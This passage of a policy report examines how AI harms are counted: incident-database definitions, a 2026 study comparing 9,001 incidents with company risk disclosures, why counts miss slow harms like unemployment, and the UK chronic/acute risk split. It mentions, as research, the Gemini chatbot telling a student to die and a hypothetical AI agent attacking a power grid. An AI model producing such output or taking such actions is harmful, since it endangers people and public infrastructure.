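The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Researchers therefore depend mainly on public databases, whose compilers work largely from news stories and have to decide what counts as one entry.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, separates harm events, in which harm has occurred, from harm issues, in which it could occur. The AI Incident Database similarly uses "issue" for an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected. Neither definition depends on how slowly a harm develops. If two million people are out of work after three years of dismissals at thousands of firms, the harm is actual, so it is not an issue. CSET would class it as an event, though that word fits poorly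 with a harm so gradual and widespread.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents and company filings, provides the best available evidence on what gets counted in practice. It covers 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, collected from three public databases, including the AI Incident Database. It follows that database in counting "each harmful event or ongoing episode" as one incident. This solves part of the problem, because an episode can last for years.

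Their codebook has rules that bear directly on the unemployment case:

- Coders record only harm that has occurred, not harm that people fear.
- Each incident gets one risk type. Job losses belong to a type that also includes worse working conditions, surveillance of workers and wider inequality.
- Each incident also gets one "impact layer", for where the harm first arose: in what the system did, in how people used it, or in wider systems such as labor markets. A harm that exists only in aggregate belongs to the last of these, the systemic layer.
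- Later lawsuits, investigations, fines and recalls are part of the original incident.

A news report that a bank replaced 500 clerks with AI would produce one entry in an incident database. Coders could not attach the riots to that entry, because the riots are not a response to any one employer. To record the riots separately, coders would first have to determine that AI helped cause them. Even then, the database would have two entries and no record that one harm led to the other.

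### What companies disclosed

Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI goes on to cause. US-listed companies must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and could compare 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after they occurred.

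Two language models coded the incidents and the filings using the same 24 risk types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). An incident counted as disclosed if the company's filing mentioned the same type of risk. This test is generous, since even a vague sentence like Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" could satisfy it.

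Even so, in 950 cases (50%), companies did not disclose the risk type before or after the incident. They disclosed it both before and after in 845 cases, only after in 99, and only before in seven.

Two November 2024 incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings had already warned of harmful content. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. No filing mentioned that type of risk.

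Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of "social system harms", which are damage to the information environment, democratic processes or the distribution of power. To check whether this gap arose because some companies disclose more than others, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. In the shuffled data, companies disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance, compared with 1% in the actual data.

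The 2% covers only social system harms, not indirect harm in general. Job losses, for example, are in a middle group, in which companies never disclosed between 55% and 64% of incidents of each type. Companies had not disclosed the risk type in advance for 68 employment incidents, and they disclosed it afterwards for 14 of those.

Indirectness doesn't explain the pattern well either. Companies failed to disclose 60% of harms in the systemic layer and 44% of those that arose in the system's own behavior, a modest difference. In every layer, they disclosed almost no social system harms. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that disclosure depends instead on whether anyone can make the company pay. Someone who suffers discrimination can file a complaint or a lawsuit, but hardly anyone can sue over the decline of public debate. The researchers acknowledge that they observed only disclosures, not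 costs, so companies may have faced financial risks that they failed to disclose.

The sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no listed company.

### Why counts can't measure slow or indirect harm

Counts of incidents in a database can help spot new kinds of failure, but they are a poor measure of how much slow or indirect harm AI causes. Better reporting would solve only some of the problems with this measure.

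Suppose one company announces that it will replace 10,000 of its staff with AI, while 5,000 small firms each replace 20 people without an announcement. Newspapers will cover the large company, so a database will probably contain one incident for it and none for the small firms, even though they cut 100,000 jobs, ten times as many. If journalists investigated all 5,000 small firms, the database would contain 5,000 incidents for them and one for the large company, which would exaggerate the difference.

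Incident counts also omit duration. A chatbot insulting someone for a minute and a ten-year episode of unemployment can each be one incident. An analyst could add the duration to each entry, but would then be measuring person-years of unemployment and would no longer need the count.

Some of the harm also involves no occurrence that anyone could report. When firms reduce their staff by not replacing people who retire, nobody is dismissed, but a young person looking for a first office job can't find one. That person may never know that AI was the reason, and no reporter could identify a job that a firm decided not to advertise.

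The last difficulty in counting the riots is deciding whether AI was one of their causes. Unemployment, unpopular politicians and rising rents all contribute, so the count would depend on how much AI had to contribute before a riot qualified.

Economists already have better tools for the first half of the case. They can compare employment in occupations that AI affects heavily with employment in similar occupations that it hardly affects. This lets them measure a quantity that rises and falls over time without identifying any incidents.

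### Chronic and acute risks in the UK

The UK government's 2023 National Risk Register separates acute risks, which are discrete events such as a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which gradually weaken the economy, society or national security. It classes AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. In 2025 the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks.

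In the table, each scheme is applied to the two halves of the unemployment case.

| Scheme | Job losses over three years | One night of riots | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | No | The model did none of the three listed things |
| RAISE Act as first passed | No | No | No weapon of mass destruction, and no criminal conduct by a model |
| AI Act: systemic risk | Possibly | Possibly | Whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models |
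| Code of Practice | Not specified | Not specified | Signatories could still identify either as a further risk |
| AI Act: serious incident | No | Probably not | No AI system malfunctioned |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No | No | The job losses are gradual and reversible, and the riots too small |
| Codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues | Only those in news reports | Only if coders find that AI played a part | Each entry is one event or episode |
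| UK risk register | Chronic | Acute | Whether the harm is gradual or sudden |

Only the UK scheme has a clear place for both a slow stress and the sudden crisis it can make more likely. Officials can follow unemployment for years as a chronic risk, and police can prepare for public disorder as an acute one.

But only some of AI's effects are chronic. A biological attack planned with a model's help would be acute, and so would an AI agent's attack on a power grid. The register lists such attacks separately, whether or not AI is involved. Without cross-references between the two lists, an official who looked only under AI could miss these sudden dangers, and one who looked only at the acute risks could miss AI's part in making them more likely.
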